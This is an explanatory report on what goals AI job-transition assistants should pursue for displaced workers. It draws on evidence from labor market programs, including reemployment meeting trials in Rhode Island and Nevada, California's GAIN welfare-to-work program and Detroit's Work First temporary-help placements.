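# What AI job-transition assistants should optimize for: evidence from labor market programs

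## Displaced workers, AI assistants and the outcomes they could aim for

A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because the employer closed, moved or cut the work. Every two years, the US government asks adults whether this happened to them in the previous three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) gives the latest count of 3.3 million people who lost a job this way between January 2023 and December 2025 after at least three years in it. That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of the 3.3 million were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and the rest had left the labor force.

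Some displaced workers now get advice from job-transition assistants, programs that help jobseekers decide where to apply, what to learn, which occupation to try and how to present themselves. Developers must decide, explicitly or by default, what the advice should aim for: a quick return to work, a job that fits, higher earnings over the following years, better health and well-being, or whatever the worker asked for. These goals can conflict. Designers of public programs for jobseekers faced the same choice long before chatbots existed, and researchers have measured the effects of many of those programs on participants.

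### What job loss costs

Economists measure the cost of a job loss against what the worker would have earned by keeping the job. The classic estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms earned on average 25 percent less per year over the long term than they would have otherwise. The working paper (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) compares the quarterly earnings of Pennsylvania workers who left their firms with those of similar workers who stayed, from 1974 to 1986. Earnings began to fall three years before the separation and were still $1,500 a quarter below the expected level six years after it. Manufacturing workers who found new jobs in manufacturing ended up about 20 percent below their expected earnings, and those who left the sector ended up 38 percent below. The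 sample excludes the worst cases, people who had no wages for a whole calendar year, so most of the measured loss is lower pay among people at work.

In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026) estimate the effects of workplace closures in Sweden, including people with no earnings. Annual earnings fell by 24 percent in the short run, employment fell by 15 percentage points, and about a third of the earnings loss remained after ten years. The tenth of workers whom their statistical model ranked as most exposed lost almost half their earnings, roughly eight times the loss of the least exposed tenth. Older workers and those with less schooling did worse.

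*Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found that in West Germany the most common loss over five years was only three months' pay, and that about a quarter of workers gained. A minority with catastrophic losses drives the average. The two teams differ on how well anyone can predict who will be in that minority. Athey and colleagues could rank workers using facts known before the closure. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such facts explain only a small fraction of the variation in losses, even among people of the same age, sex and education who left the same firm. Both can be right, because a ranking can separate the average losses of large groups and still predict one person's loss poorly. A resume therefore probably gives an assistant little more than a first guess about how much help someone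 needs.

Longer time out of work is associated with larger earnings losses. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) used US payroll records to group people who left shrinking firms by how long they went without a job. Those who found a new employer within the same quarter lost no earnings on average. Those out of work for a year or more were still earning over $3,000 a quarter less six years later.

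This does not establish that displaced workers should take the first job on offer. Workers were not randomly assigned to short or long spells without work, and those who find work fast may differ from those who do not. The pattern held when the study compared workers from the same firm and controlled for earlier spells without work, so it favors the explanation that joblessness itself does damage. Even so, workers who moved directly to a new job tended to land at better-paying firms, so the finding may not apply to those who accept a worse job to get back to work sooner.

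The share of the earnings loss that comes from lower wages, rather than less work, also varies. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) studies workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession and traces most of their loss to hourly wages, which dropped at displacement and recovered slowly. But *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job* finds that full-time workers who made $15 an hour or less were earning 13 percent less six years later, mostly because they worked fewer hours or not at all.

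Displacement also harms health, although the evidence is less consistent. Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, followed 590,823 Finns from the recession of the early 1990s until 2020 and found a 9 percent higher risk of death among the displaced. *In Sickness and in Health* (2025) finds 1,100 additional deaths for every 100,000 displaced men, 40 percent of them among the men's spouses, and no such effect when a woman lost her job. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, pooled longitudinal studies and found that symptoms of depression, anxiety and distress were about 0.2 standard deviations higher among unemployed people and fell by 0.2 to 0.3 after a return to work. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low. In the Netherlands, Been, Suari-Andreu and Knoef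 (2025), in *The short-run effects of unexpected job loss on health*, found no immediate harm, and fewer headaches and less fatigue. They suggest that relief from work stress at first outweighs worry about money. This does not contradict the Finnish finding, which covers deaths over decades.

### What the assistants do, and who runs them

The simplest assistants match a saved profile against new vacancies and send alerts. Chatbots built on large language models can also rewrite a resume, draft a cover letter, rehearse an interview, or talk through a change of occupation. Public employment agencies run some of these assistants, usually on a vendor's software. South Carolina's agency, for example, offers an automated job referral service called Virtual Recruiter, made by Geographic Solutions. Job boards build recommendations into their listings. Nonprofits act as advocates and funders. Jobs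 for the Future's *AI for Economic Opportunity and Advancement* (2025) lists career navigation and coaching among its priorities, and Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reported that the nonprofit RAISE US was starting with more than $500 million for new forms of education and training. AI companies supply general chatbots that people can consult without joining a program. Several of these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed on to a worker-transition effort led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, according to The Star's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026). Other vendors sell to the employers doing the layoffs. Callings.ai launched one such product in October 2026, promoted in the headline of IT Business Net's *Callings.ai Launches Outplacement 2.0 at HR Tech 2026* (2026) as a way to turn exits into "lasting talent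 relationships".

### Five things an assistant could aim for

Each candidate objective needs a definition that someone could actually measure:

- Speed of reemployment: the number of weeks from the layoff to the first week of paid work.
- Match quality, or how well the job fits the worker: whether, a year after the layoff, the person holds a job paying at least 90 percent of the old hourly wage. People without a job count as a no.
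- Earnings over several years: total pay in the five years after the layoff, with zeros for periods without work.
- Wellbeing: the score on a standard questionnaire about depression and anxiety, six months after the layoff.
- The worker's own stated goals: what the person wrote down before getting any help, and how far they judge a year later that they have reached it.

The 90 percent threshold is arbitrary, and pay is a narrow measure of fit. Jobs for the Future defines a quality job by pay, benefits, stability, chances to learn and a safe, supportive workplace. Counting jobless people as falling below the threshold matters more than exactly where it is set. If an evaluator looks only at the wages of people who found work, an assistant that helped the hardest-to-place workers into modestly paid jobs will appear to have lowered match quality.

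Ruth, a hypothetical worker, is 46 and processed insurance claims for $26 an hour until her employer closed the department. She could start Monday at a warehouse ten minutes from home for $19 an hour. A hospital billing office has offered her $25 an hour, but the job starts in ten weeks and is a 90-minute commute each way. She could also take a year-long course to become a surgical technologist, with the fees covered. The course would give her an 80 percent chance of a job at $34 an hour, and otherwise she would do warehouse work at $19. Ruth's father lives with her, and she wants to be home by six.

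With 2,000 paid hours a year, and leaving out raises, taxes and benefits, her expected total pay looks like this:

| Time since the decision | Warehouse | Billing office | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $19,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| 18 months | $57,000 | $65,000 | $31,000 |
| 3 years | $114,000 | $140,000 | $124,000 |
| 5 years | $190,000 | $240,000 | $248,000 |

An assistant built for speed would tell Ruth to take the warehouse job, and might press her to lower her reservation wage, the lowest pay she would accept. One built for match quality would tell her to wait for the billing office, which pays 96 percent of her old wage. Over five years, the course comes out slightly ahead of the billing office, but it would fall behind if her chance of success were below about 74 percent. The warehouse job comes last over five years. After six months the order is reversed, with the warehouse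 job first and the course last.

Aiming for Ruth's own goal leads to different advice. The warehouse job meets that goal as things stand, but the most useful step might be to ask the billing office whether she could work from home most days, which is not on the list of options. Wellbeing is the hardest outcome to turn into advice, because the studies that Sterud and colleagues pooled support a return to work in general and don't show which job would be better for her. An assistant aiming for wellbeing might leave the choice of job for later and begin with her sleep, or with how long her savings will last.

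### Who prefers which

Ruth would live with the result for years, so the longer-run measures are closest to her interest, unless she needs money for rent now. If she draws $450 a week, waiting for the billing office costs the agency that pays her benefits $4,500, while most of the gain from the better job goes to her. *South Carolina Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessments (RESEA)* (Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), the registration for a trial of Virtual Recruiter, lists weeks of benefits, total benefits paid and the share of people who use up their benefits as its first three outcomes. It also lists earnings and employment a year and a half after the claim began.

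Funders have to show results before the money runs out, which favors outcomes they can count within a grant period, such as placements or courses completed. Vendors' incentives depend on who pays them. A job board that charges employers for applications gains from more applications, and a chatbot sold by subscription gains from continued use, which would end if the user found a job. An employer that buys an assistant for departing staff presumably wants them to leave quietly. AI companies would also benefit from quick placements as evidence that workers can adapt to their products. These incentives don't show that any particular vendor steers people badly, but when nobody chooses an objective, the one that gets measured is likely to suit whoever is paying.

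### How to tell what help achieves

An outcome is what happened to a person, such as having a job six months later. An impact is the difference between that outcome and what would have happened without the help. Athey and colleagues write the effect of losing a job on worker $i$ as $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, earnings with the loss minus earnings without it, and the same notation works for assistance. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person, so a placement rate alone is weak evidence of impact. If 66 percent of a vendor's users find work, that matches the rate for long-serving displaced workers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, who had whatever help they happened to have.

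Before-and-after comparisons can mislead. With only one year of earlier data, Jacobson and colleagues would have underestimated the earnings loss by nearly half, because workers' pay was already depressed in the year before they lost their jobs. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead. Before the South Carolina trial, only 5.4 percent of the claimants in question used Virtual Recruiter, and they may well have been more determined or more comfortable with computers than the rest, either of which would help them find work even without the tool.

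Random assignment deals with this. In the South Carolina design, staff offer to sign up randomly chosen claimants for the service and make no such offer to the rest, with about 8,500 people expected in each group. With groups that large, determination, skill and local demand should be nearly the same in both, so a later difference in average earnings is the average impact of the offer.

People can decline the offer, and people in the other group can sign up on their own. The comparison therefore gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered a service, whether or not people used it. Suppose the offer raised use from 5 to 55 percent and employment from 60 to 62 percent. The intention-to-treat effect would be 2 percentage points. If the offer helped only by getting more people to use the service, the average effect on those extra users would be 2 divided by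 0.5, or 4 points. Dropping the people who declined would be a mistake because it would bring back the differences between joiners and others that random assignment had removed.

Trials take time, and the South Carolina one runs until September 2028. In the meantime everyone relies on proxies, which are easily observed measures that stand in for the outcome that matters. Applications sent, user ratings and weeks of benefits are all proxies. Weeks of benefits fall when someone finds work, but also when someone gives up claiming. Earnings after six months are a proxy for earnings after five years, and in Ruth's case choosing by them would have led to the worst option. A proxy can do damage once money depends on it, as happened under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US training program of the 1980s and 1990s.

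Researchers have tested three main types of program. Job search assistance helps people find and apply for jobs through meetings, resume advice and referrals. Training teaches the skills for an occupation, usually over months in which the person earns little and searches less for work. Counseling consists of repeated conversations with an adviser about plans, obstacles and morale, and is often part of the other two. A chatbot can offer some of each in a single conversation, so its designers have to make the choice among them that program organizers would otherwise make.

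## Faster reemployment: the Rhode Island trial of mandatory job search meetings

Speed of reemployment is the easiest of the five objectives to measure. Most US states now run a federal program that aims at it directly, Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment, which requires some people on unemployment insurance to meet a job coach early in their claim. The meetings are meant to get them back to work sooner and to check that they still qualify for benefits. *Rhode Island Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program Evaluation* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2025) reports a large randomized trial of Rhode Island's version.

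### Two required meetings

Every Wednesday from February 9, 2022 to September 27, 2023, Rhode Island's labor department listed the people due to receive their first benefit payment, and a computer picked about 150 of them at random (135 from May 2023). Each got a letter and had 18 days to book and attend a meeting with a job coach, or to report a start date for a job. Every Monday, staff listed the people who had done neither, and by Wednesday they stopped those people's benefits. Claimants had to attend a meeting to restart their payments.

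Most meetings took place online. The coach checked that the claimant was eligible and able to work, then discussed their skills and career goals. The coach also showed them how to search the state's job site, helped tailor their resume to particular jobs and often ran a mock interview. Claimants from declining industries could get a referral to training or a skills assessment that pointed them to sectors with more openings. At a second required meeting, the claimant handed in a record of 30 days of job searching. Rhode Island made the second meeting optional in June 2024, so its current program requires less than the one in the trial.

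A chatbot could attempt much of the coaching, but it has no equivalent of the letter. Claimants who were not picked could use the same services voluntarily, but only five of them completed the program.

### What the trial found

The analysis covers 23,549 people, 11,700 of them selected and 11,849 not. Li and colleagues left out veterans, whom the state always selects, along with fraudulent claims and two weeks with no random draw. They tracked benefits for 78 weeks and wages for five full calendar quarters. Someone counts as reemployed if they had wages in at least two of the second to fifth quarters. The wage figure is the sum of a person's two highest-wage quarters among those four, doubled to give an annual amount.

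| Outcome | Average for those not selected | Effect of selection | 95 percent interval | Change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks on benefits | 17.3 | 1.99 fewer | 1.75 to 2.24 fewer | −11.5% |
| Reemployed | 75.0% | +1.47 points | +0.32 to +2.62 points | +2.0% |
| Annualized wages | $33,043 | +$1,153 | +$166 to +$2,141 | +3.5% |

These are intention-to-treat effects, so they average over all selected claimants, including the 31 percent who neither completed the meetings nor had an exemption. The benefit estimate is precise, but the other two are less so. Even with more than 23,000 people, the confidence interval for reemployment comes close to zero.

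A simple comparison of the two groups would have missed the gains in work. Average wages were only $29 higher among those selected, and their reemployment rate was only a quarter of a percentage point higher. This is because the state selected roughly the same number of people each week, however many had applied. Suppose it picks 150 people in a quiet week with 200 claimants and 150 in a busy week with 400. In the quiet week, those picked go on to earn an average of $31,000 and the rest $30,000. In the busy week, those picked earn $37,000 and the rest $36,000. The program adds $1,000 in both weeks, but the pooled averages are $34,000 for those picked and $35,000 for the rest, because most of the rest come from the busy week, when claimants earn more.

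Li and colleagues therefore compared people only with others from the same week and averaged the weekly differences, giving larger weeks more weight:

$$\hat\tau = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{n}\,\hat\tau_t$$

Here $\hat\tau_t$ is the difference between the groups in week $t$, $n_t$ is the number of claimants that week and $n$ is the total. The researchers committed to this method before the analysis. Two alternative methods gave wage gains of $1,137 and $1,100, so the result depends little on which of the three methods is used.

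The wage records cover only Rhode Island employers, so someone who found work in Massachusetts or became self-employed appears to have no job. Nearly 16 percent of the state's workers commuted to jobs outside it in 2016–2020. To check whether selection had changed how many people this affected, Li and colleagues counted the claimants who stopped drawing benefits before using them up but had no recorded wages in any of the five quarters. There were 3,325, and their share did not differ significantly between the groups after adjustment for the week. If selection did not affect work outside the state, the missing jobs make the measured gains too small. But some of the 3,325 may have given up looking, and the records don't show which ones. An assistant judged by Rhode Island's wage records would also get no credit for helping someone find a better job in another state.

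### Benefit weeks and paid work

In percentage terms, benefit weeks fell more than three times as much as wages rose, partly because two weeks is a large share of 17 weeks on benefits but a small share of a 52-week year. Li and colleagues calculate that replacing 1.99 weeks of benefits with work at the control group's average pay would add $1,265 a year, close to the estimated gain of $1,153. The simplest explanation is that people went back to work about two weeks sooner, but they note that one extra week of work combined with slightly better pay could give the same total. The wage measure also begins three to six months after selection, so it misses much of the period when claimants were leaving benefits.

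Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment*, estimate that the state saved $2.64 in benefits for every dollar it spent on the program. The savings came from paying claimants less, on average $676 each within the benefit year. Claimants also earned $1,153 more in wages, so they gained perhaps $500 each before taxes. This figure is rough because the two amounts cover different periods.

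Benefit weeks can also fall without much change in employment. Li and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the program's effect on different kinds of claimants. The predicted gain in reemployment was about 2 percentage points for people who had earned under $40,000, but only 0.3 points for those who had earned over $100,000. Yet the predicted fall in benefit weeks was between 1.67 and 2.24 weeks for everyone. Judged by benefit weeks, the program worked about equally well for both groups. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but a separate trial supports the same point more directly.

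That trial tested an earlier version of the federal program in Indiana, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. Abt Global's *Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment (REA) Program Final Report* (2020) found that the program reduced benefit receipt by 1.3 weeks. About half of that was extra time in work, and the other half was time with neither a job nor benefits. The report also found that earnings rose by $465, or 2 percent, in the first year.

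This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to score a job-transition assistant on how quickly its users leave benefits. One assistant might get people hired two weeks sooner, while another might send so many paperwork reminders that some people drop their claims two weeks early. Both would earn the same score, though the second would leave its users poorer. The earnings and employment data in the South Carolina trial could show the difference.

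### How Rhode Island compares with earlier trials

A US Department of Labor clearinghouse lists 30 studies of programs like this one, by Li and colleagues' count, and rates 19 of them as strong evidence of cause and effect. Nine of the 19 found gains in employment and seven found gains in wages. There are fewer than 19 separate tests, because one report covering four states appears four times. None of the studies evaluates the current federal program in full. The earlier trials found savings in benefits more often than gains in employment. In New Jersey in the 1980s, for example, claimants drew less in benefits but were no more likely to be working, and a trial in North Dakota found no significant effect on either.

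The largest gains were in Nevada. From July to December 2009, when unemployment there averaged over 12 percent, the state randomly assigned 4,673 new claimants to a single required meeting and 27,120 others to none. The meeting lasted about an hour and combined an eligibility check with help on a work search plan and resume, and referrals to specific employers (Michaelides and Mueser 2017, *Are Reemployment Services Effective?*). Those assigned to it spent 4.4 fewer weeks on benefits. They were 8.2 percentage points more likely to be working in the second quarter after their claim began, and they earned $2,607 (18 percent) more over six quarters. The meeting cost about $201 per person.

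The recession explains part of the difference from Rhode Island. Emergency legislation had extended benefits to as long as 99 weeks, so a person who found work early avoided a much longer period on benefits. Michaelides and Mueser estimate that without the extension, time on benefits would have fallen by 1.9 weeks, almost the same as in Rhode Island. The recession is a weaker explanation for the gain in earnings, because a second Nevada trial, of people who claimed in 2014–15, also found a large gain. Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial of the Nevada Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment* reports it as 13 percent, or $13,234 over five years. Nevada may have provided better help, particularly through its direct referrals. Social Programs That Work, a guide to evidence on social policy, notes that programs under the same federal name differ substantially from state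 to state.

### Help or the requirement to attend

In all of these trials, the state threatened to stop the benefits of people who did not attend. Some people may have left benefits because the coaching helped them find work, and others because they wanted to avoid the meeting. A voluntary assistant can reduce time on benefits only by helping people find work.

An early trial in Kentucky tried to separate the effect of requiring people to use job search services from the effect of the services themselves. In the mid-1990s, the state scored claimants on how long they were likely to stay on benefits and required those with the highest scores to use the services. When an office had too few places for everyone with the same score, it chose among them at random. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) compared 1,236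 people who were chosen at random with 745 who were not. Being chosen cut benefit receipt by 2.2 weeks and raised later earnings by over $1,000. Many of the additional people who left benefits did so when the letter arrived, before they had received any help. The earnings gain came only in the first two quarters, as one would expect if people who were ready to work had just started sooner.

Departures in Nevada followed a different pattern. In the first five weeks, when the letters went out and most meetings took place, 15.6 percent of selected claimants left benefits, compared with 9.8 percent of the others. Among those still claiming after week five, 29.6 percent of the selected and 24.1 percent of the others left during the next ten weeks. By then, most people had met the requirement and had no further meeting to avoid. Early departures could distort the later comparison by changing who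 remained in each group, but Michaelides and Mueser calculate that this could explain less than a third of the later gap. This suggests that the help itself had an effect. They acknowledge, however, that counselors may have implicitly pressured people to search harder, so some of the later effect may still have come from pressure.

Comparisons between programs also favor giving claimants help. *The Labor Market Effects of US Reemployment Policy* (Michaelides and Mueser, 2020) examines four programs from the Great Recession. The one that only referred people to services had the smallest effects, which came from claimants leaving to avoid the requirement. Two programs that reviewed eligibility had larger effects, and the one that added required counseling had the largest. For young claimants in the same programs, Mueser and coauthors found that monitoring and referrals cut benefits but barely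 affected employment, while adding counseling clearly raised employment and earnings. However, other differences between the programs could account for some of the ranking.

Rhode Island's trial cannot separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the help, because everyone selected received both the letter and the offer of help. Li and colleagues had planned to estimate the effect of completing the meetings, but dropped this when they realized that the letter probably had an effect of its own. They recommend a trial with a third group that gets only the eligibility check. Michaelides, Mueser and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Wisconsin Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program*, found that a second required session reduced benefits further, but this doesn't separate the two effects either, because the session added both help and another obligation.

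The requirement also got people to accept help they would not have looked for. In Nevada, 68 percent of selected claimants received at least one counseling service, compared with 10 percent of the others. Only five people volunteered in Rhode Island, which suggests that few people might use a similar service unprompted, although opening an app is easier than booking a meeting. The developers of a voluntary assistant should not expect to match the 1.99 weeks or the $1,153, because part of each effect may come from the threat, and only people who chose to use the assistant would benefit from its help.

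### Does speed cost job quality?

Getting people back to work sooner would not be worth it if it put them in worse jobs. In the model that Black and colleagues use, better job leads raise a jobseeker's reservation wage, the lowest wage they will accept, because holding out for more becomes worthwhile. Pressure lowers it by making unemployment less attractive. Help and pressure can therefore shorten a job search by the same number of weeks but have opposite effects on the quality of the job a person gets.

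The Rhode Island results show no sign of worse jobs. The wage gain was $1,195 a year in the second quarter after selection, almost the same as the longer-run figure, and it had not faded by the fifth quarter. But the trial provides little evidence about whether the jobs were good matches, because five quarters is a short time and the state's data on hours, which recorded some people as working more than 168 hours a week, were too unreliable to calculate hourly pay.

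Manoli, Michaelides and Patel (2018), in *Long-Term and Heterogeneous Effects of Job-Search Assistance*, used tax records to follow Nevada's 2009 claimants until 2017. Employment in the program group was 4.2 percentage points higher in the first year and 2.8 points higher in 2014, after which the difference was no longer statistically significant. Earnings were higher throughout, by a total of $18,879 over eight years. If the program had pushed most people into jobs that soon ended, losses should have appeared later, but on average they did not.

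The program may have hurt some claimants, which an average would not show. Manoli and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict effects for different kinds of claimants, and for 30 to 40 percent it predicted that the program lowered their chance of having a job in 2017. These were mostly people with high employment rates. Manoli and colleagues suggest that workers with skills in demand, who would have found a good match alone, searched more widely on a counselor's advice or took the first available job under pressure. These losses are predicted, not observed, and because the average effect in 2017 was near zero, some predictions would be negative by chance. Still, the pattern is a reason for an assistant to ask what someone is already doing before telling them to change it.

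Harsher pressure does appear to lower job quality. In Switzerland, caseworkers can warn claimants who break the rules and then temporarily cut their benefits. Arni, Lalive and van Ours (2013), in *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?*, found that both warnings and cuts moved people into work faster, but also moved some out of the labor force. Both lowered later earnings, and cuts also led to jobs that ended sooner. The overall effect on income after unemployment was negative. Caseworkers did not choose whom to sanction at random, so these findings depend on a statistical model to separate the effect of sanctions from differences in who receives them. Rhode Island's results may have been better because the pressure was lighter. Claimants there could keep their full benefits by attending two meetings, while Swiss workers whose benefits were cut had less money to live on as they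 searched.

Longer benefits reduce the pressure to find work, so their effect on pay is another way to test what that pressure does. The two best-known studies compare workers just above and just below the age at which they qualified for longer benefits. In Austria, people who lost a job after turning 40 could draw benefits for 39 weeks instead of 30. Nekoei and Weber (2017), in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?*, found that the extension raised pay in the next job by about 0.5 percent, mainly because people found work at better-paying firms. In Germany, benefits rose from 12 to 18 months at age 42. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2016), in *The Effect of Unemployment Benefits and Nonemployment Durations on Wages*, found that the longer entitlement lowered pay.

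The two results are compatible if extra benefits affect wages in two ways. They let people hold out for a better job, which raises pay, and they lengthen the time out of work, which lowers the pay that employers offer. Roughly:

$$\text{change in pay} \approx \text{gain from being selective} - (\text{monthly fall in offers} \times \text{extra months out of work})$$

The German study estimates that wage offers fall by about 0.8 percent for each month out of work, and it finds little sign that longer benefits made people more selective. The German extension added several weeks to the average time without a job, so the fall in wage offers outweighed any gain from being selective. The Austrian extension added only a few days. At the German rate, that would lower pay by about a tenth of a percent, which a small gain from being selective could easily outweigh. Nekoei and Weber find the same pattern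 across other studies: the more an extension prolongs unemployment, the worse its effect on wages. The initial length of benefits may matter too, since a worker with 30 weeks may feel rushed, while one with a year has probably had time to turn down poor offers.

These wage effects are small compared with the pay gap between a good match and a bad one. If Ruth, the claims processor, had no offer from the billing office, searching for ten more weeks would lower her expected pay by about 2 percent at the German rate, while taking the warehouse job would cut her old wage by 27 percent. The larger cost of waiting would be the $760 a week the warehouse would pay her, less any benefits she draws. Whether waiting is worth that cost depends mostly on how likely she is to find something better. An assistant aiming only for speed would have no reason to estimate that likelihood.

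## Any job or the right job: welfare-to-work programs in Riverside and Detroit

The trials of required meetings tested whether claimants went back to work sooner, but staff mostly left them to choose their own jobs. Staff in US welfare-to-work programs had more influence over that choice because they found openings, sent people to employers and urged them to accept offers. Most of their clients were single mothers with little schooling and low, irregular earnings. Two of these programs, in Riverside, California, and in Detroit, had to decide whether to recommend work now or education first, and whether to treat all jobs as equally good. Developers of a job-transition assistant face the same decisions.

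### Work now or education first in California

California's Greater Avenues for Independence program (GAIN) required many people on cash welfare to look for work or study in return for their benefits. Some counties, such as Alameda and Los Angeles, put more people into basic education (classes in reading, math and English, for example), while Riverside tried to get people into jobs quickly. Its staff encouraged participants to accept even low-paying jobs, and the county judged staff partly by how many people they placed, according to Social Programs That Work (2017). Staff also urged people in basic education to look for work, and about 30 percent did. Riverside enforced the rules more strictly than most other counties. About a third of participants faced an enforcement process in their first year, though only 6 percent lost any benefits.

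Between early 1988 and mid-1990, people in six counties were randomly assigned to GAIN or a control group. The research organization MDRC followed 33,000 of them for three years or more. Riverside had the largest gains. MDRC's *GAIN* found that single parents in Riverside's program earned $3,113 more over three years than the control group, or 49 percent, compared with 22 percent across all six counties. The program cost about $3,000 per participant, and the savings more than covered it.

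This is strong evidence that Riverside's program worked for the people in it, but weaker evidence that the emphasis on quick work was the reason, because Riverside also had stricter enforcement and staff with a stake in placements. Three years is also a short time to judge education, since people earn little while they study and any gain comes later. Evaluations of occupational training have the same problem.

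Hotz, Imbens and Klerman used nine years of data from the experiment to compare Riverside with the counties that relied more on education. People had not been randomly assigned to counties, and Riverside's participants and local economy differed from those in Los Angeles. The researchers therefore combined the experimental results with statistical adjustments for differences between the counties' participants. The control groups help test these adjustments. Their members did not enter GAIN, so if the adjustments work, similar control group members in different counties should have similar outcomes.

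The ranking depended on how long the researchers followed people. An early version of the study, Hotz, Imbens and Klerman's *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, concluded that the programs focused on quick work did better in the early years but later lost their advantage. The published version, *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components* (2006), found that education and training did relatively better in the longer term.

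A program can fall behind in yearly earnings long before it falls behind in total earnings. In a hypothetical example, quick work raises earnings by $1,200 a year for three years and by $300 a year after that, while education raises them by $300 a year for three years and by $900 a year after that. Education is ahead in every year from the fourth onward, but its total gain doesn't catch up until halfway through the eighth year. After nine years it leads by $6,300 to $5,400. Someone with little savings could still reasonably prefer quick work.

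Later experiments avoided the problem of comparing counties by testing both approaches in the same city. According to a Niskanen Center commentary, education first raised earnings more than work first in Grand Rapids, and work first had no significant advantage in Atlanta among people who had finished high school, though work first did somewhat better across the experiments as a whole. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule to study before working, but it does show that an evaluation lasting a year or two can favor quick work over an approach that would do as well or better in the end. Early data can still help predict long-term effects. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) closely predicted the long-term effect of Riverside's program on employment from its first six quarters.

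### How Detroit's rotation worked

Experiments like California's encouraged Michigan and most other states to adopt welfare programs that put job placement first. Detroit's version, Work First, served applicants who did not already meet the welfare system's work requirements. The city paid nonprofit and public contractors to run it. After a week of orientation, contractors spent little on anything except getting people into jobs, either by referring them to employers or by inviting employers in to recruit. Almost half of participants found a job during the program. About a fifth of those who did worked for a temporary-help agency, a firm that employs workers and sends them to other companies, usually for short periods. The rest found direct-hire jobs, working for the company that employed them.

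Economists disagreed about whether the agency jobs helped. The jobs might give people experience and contacts, and agencies might take on workers whom other employers would reject. But the jobs are short, and they could use up time that people would otherwise spend looking for steadier work. The contractors disagreed too, and some placed far more people with agencies than others did. They could not find out who was right, because they could not see the state's wage records and followed up only the people they had placed, and only for a short time.

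Comparing workers in temporary-help jobs with workers in direct-hire jobs would mix the effects of the jobs with differences between the people who took them. *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?* (Autor and Houseman, 2010) avoids this problem by using the way Detroit assigned welfare-to-work participants to contractors. Most districts had two or three contractors, and the city sent new participants to each in turn, so a person's contractor depended on the date they applied for welfare. Within the same district and year, participants at different contractors had similar ages, work histories and past earnings, with differences no larger than chance would produce.

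If contractors offer nearly the same services except for the jobs they find, a difference in their clients' later earnings must come from those jobs. Here is a hypothetical district with three contractors:

| Contractor | Clients placed in direct-hire jobs | Clients placed in temporary-help jobs | Clients' average earnings per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 10% | $1,200 |
| B | 45% | 10% | $1,249 |
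| C | 35% | 20% | $1,176 |

For every 100 clients, contractor B finds ten more direct-hire jobs than A, and its clients earn an average of $49 more. Dividing the total gain by the ten extra jobs gives $490 per job. Contractor C finds ten more temporary-help jobs than A, and its clients earn an average of $24 less, a loss of $240 per extra job. The averages include clients who found no work, so a contractor can't look better by placing only people who would have found a job anyway.

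The analysis covers more than 37,000 spells in the program between 1999 and 2003, with 33 contractors in 12 districts. It assumes that contractors affected earnings only through the jobs they found, or at least that their other effects were unrelated to their placement rates. Autor and Houseman could partly test this because they had many more contractors than they needed to estimate the effects of agency and direct-hire placements. If some contractors had also helped people in other ways, the two placement rates would probably not have explained all the differences between contractors. They found no significant unexplained differences. Contractors who made many agency placements also tended to make many direct-hire ones, so the results are unlikely to come from bad contractors relying on agencies.

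### What happened after the day of hire

Temporary-help jobs looked slightly better at first. They paid an average of $7.83 an hour, against $7.43 for direct-hire jobs, and offered three more hours a week. A working-paper version of the study, Autor and Houseman (2005), in *Do Temporary Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?*, also reports effects in the first quarter after people entered the program, which the published article leaves out. Both kinds of job raised earnings in that quarter. The difference appeared later:

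| | Direct-hire job | Temporary-help job |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly pay at placement | $252 | $287 |
| Effect on earnings in the first quarter | +$722 | +$420 |
| Effect on earnings per quarter, quarters 2 to 8 | +$493 | −$235 |
| Effect on the chance of having work in a quarter, quarters 2 to 8 | +15 points | −3 points |

Over the seven later quarters, a direct-hire placement added $3,451 to a person's earnings. A temporary-help placement lowered earnings by $235 a quarter, or about $1,600 in total. The estimated loss is only weakly significant, so the jobs may have done no harm. The evidence against a benefit is stronger, because the 95 percent confidence interval excludes any gain above $5 a quarter. In the working paper, Autor and Houseman followed some participants for three years and found that direct-hire placements had added about $8,900, although the gain was shrinking. Temporary-help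 placements still had no significant effect.

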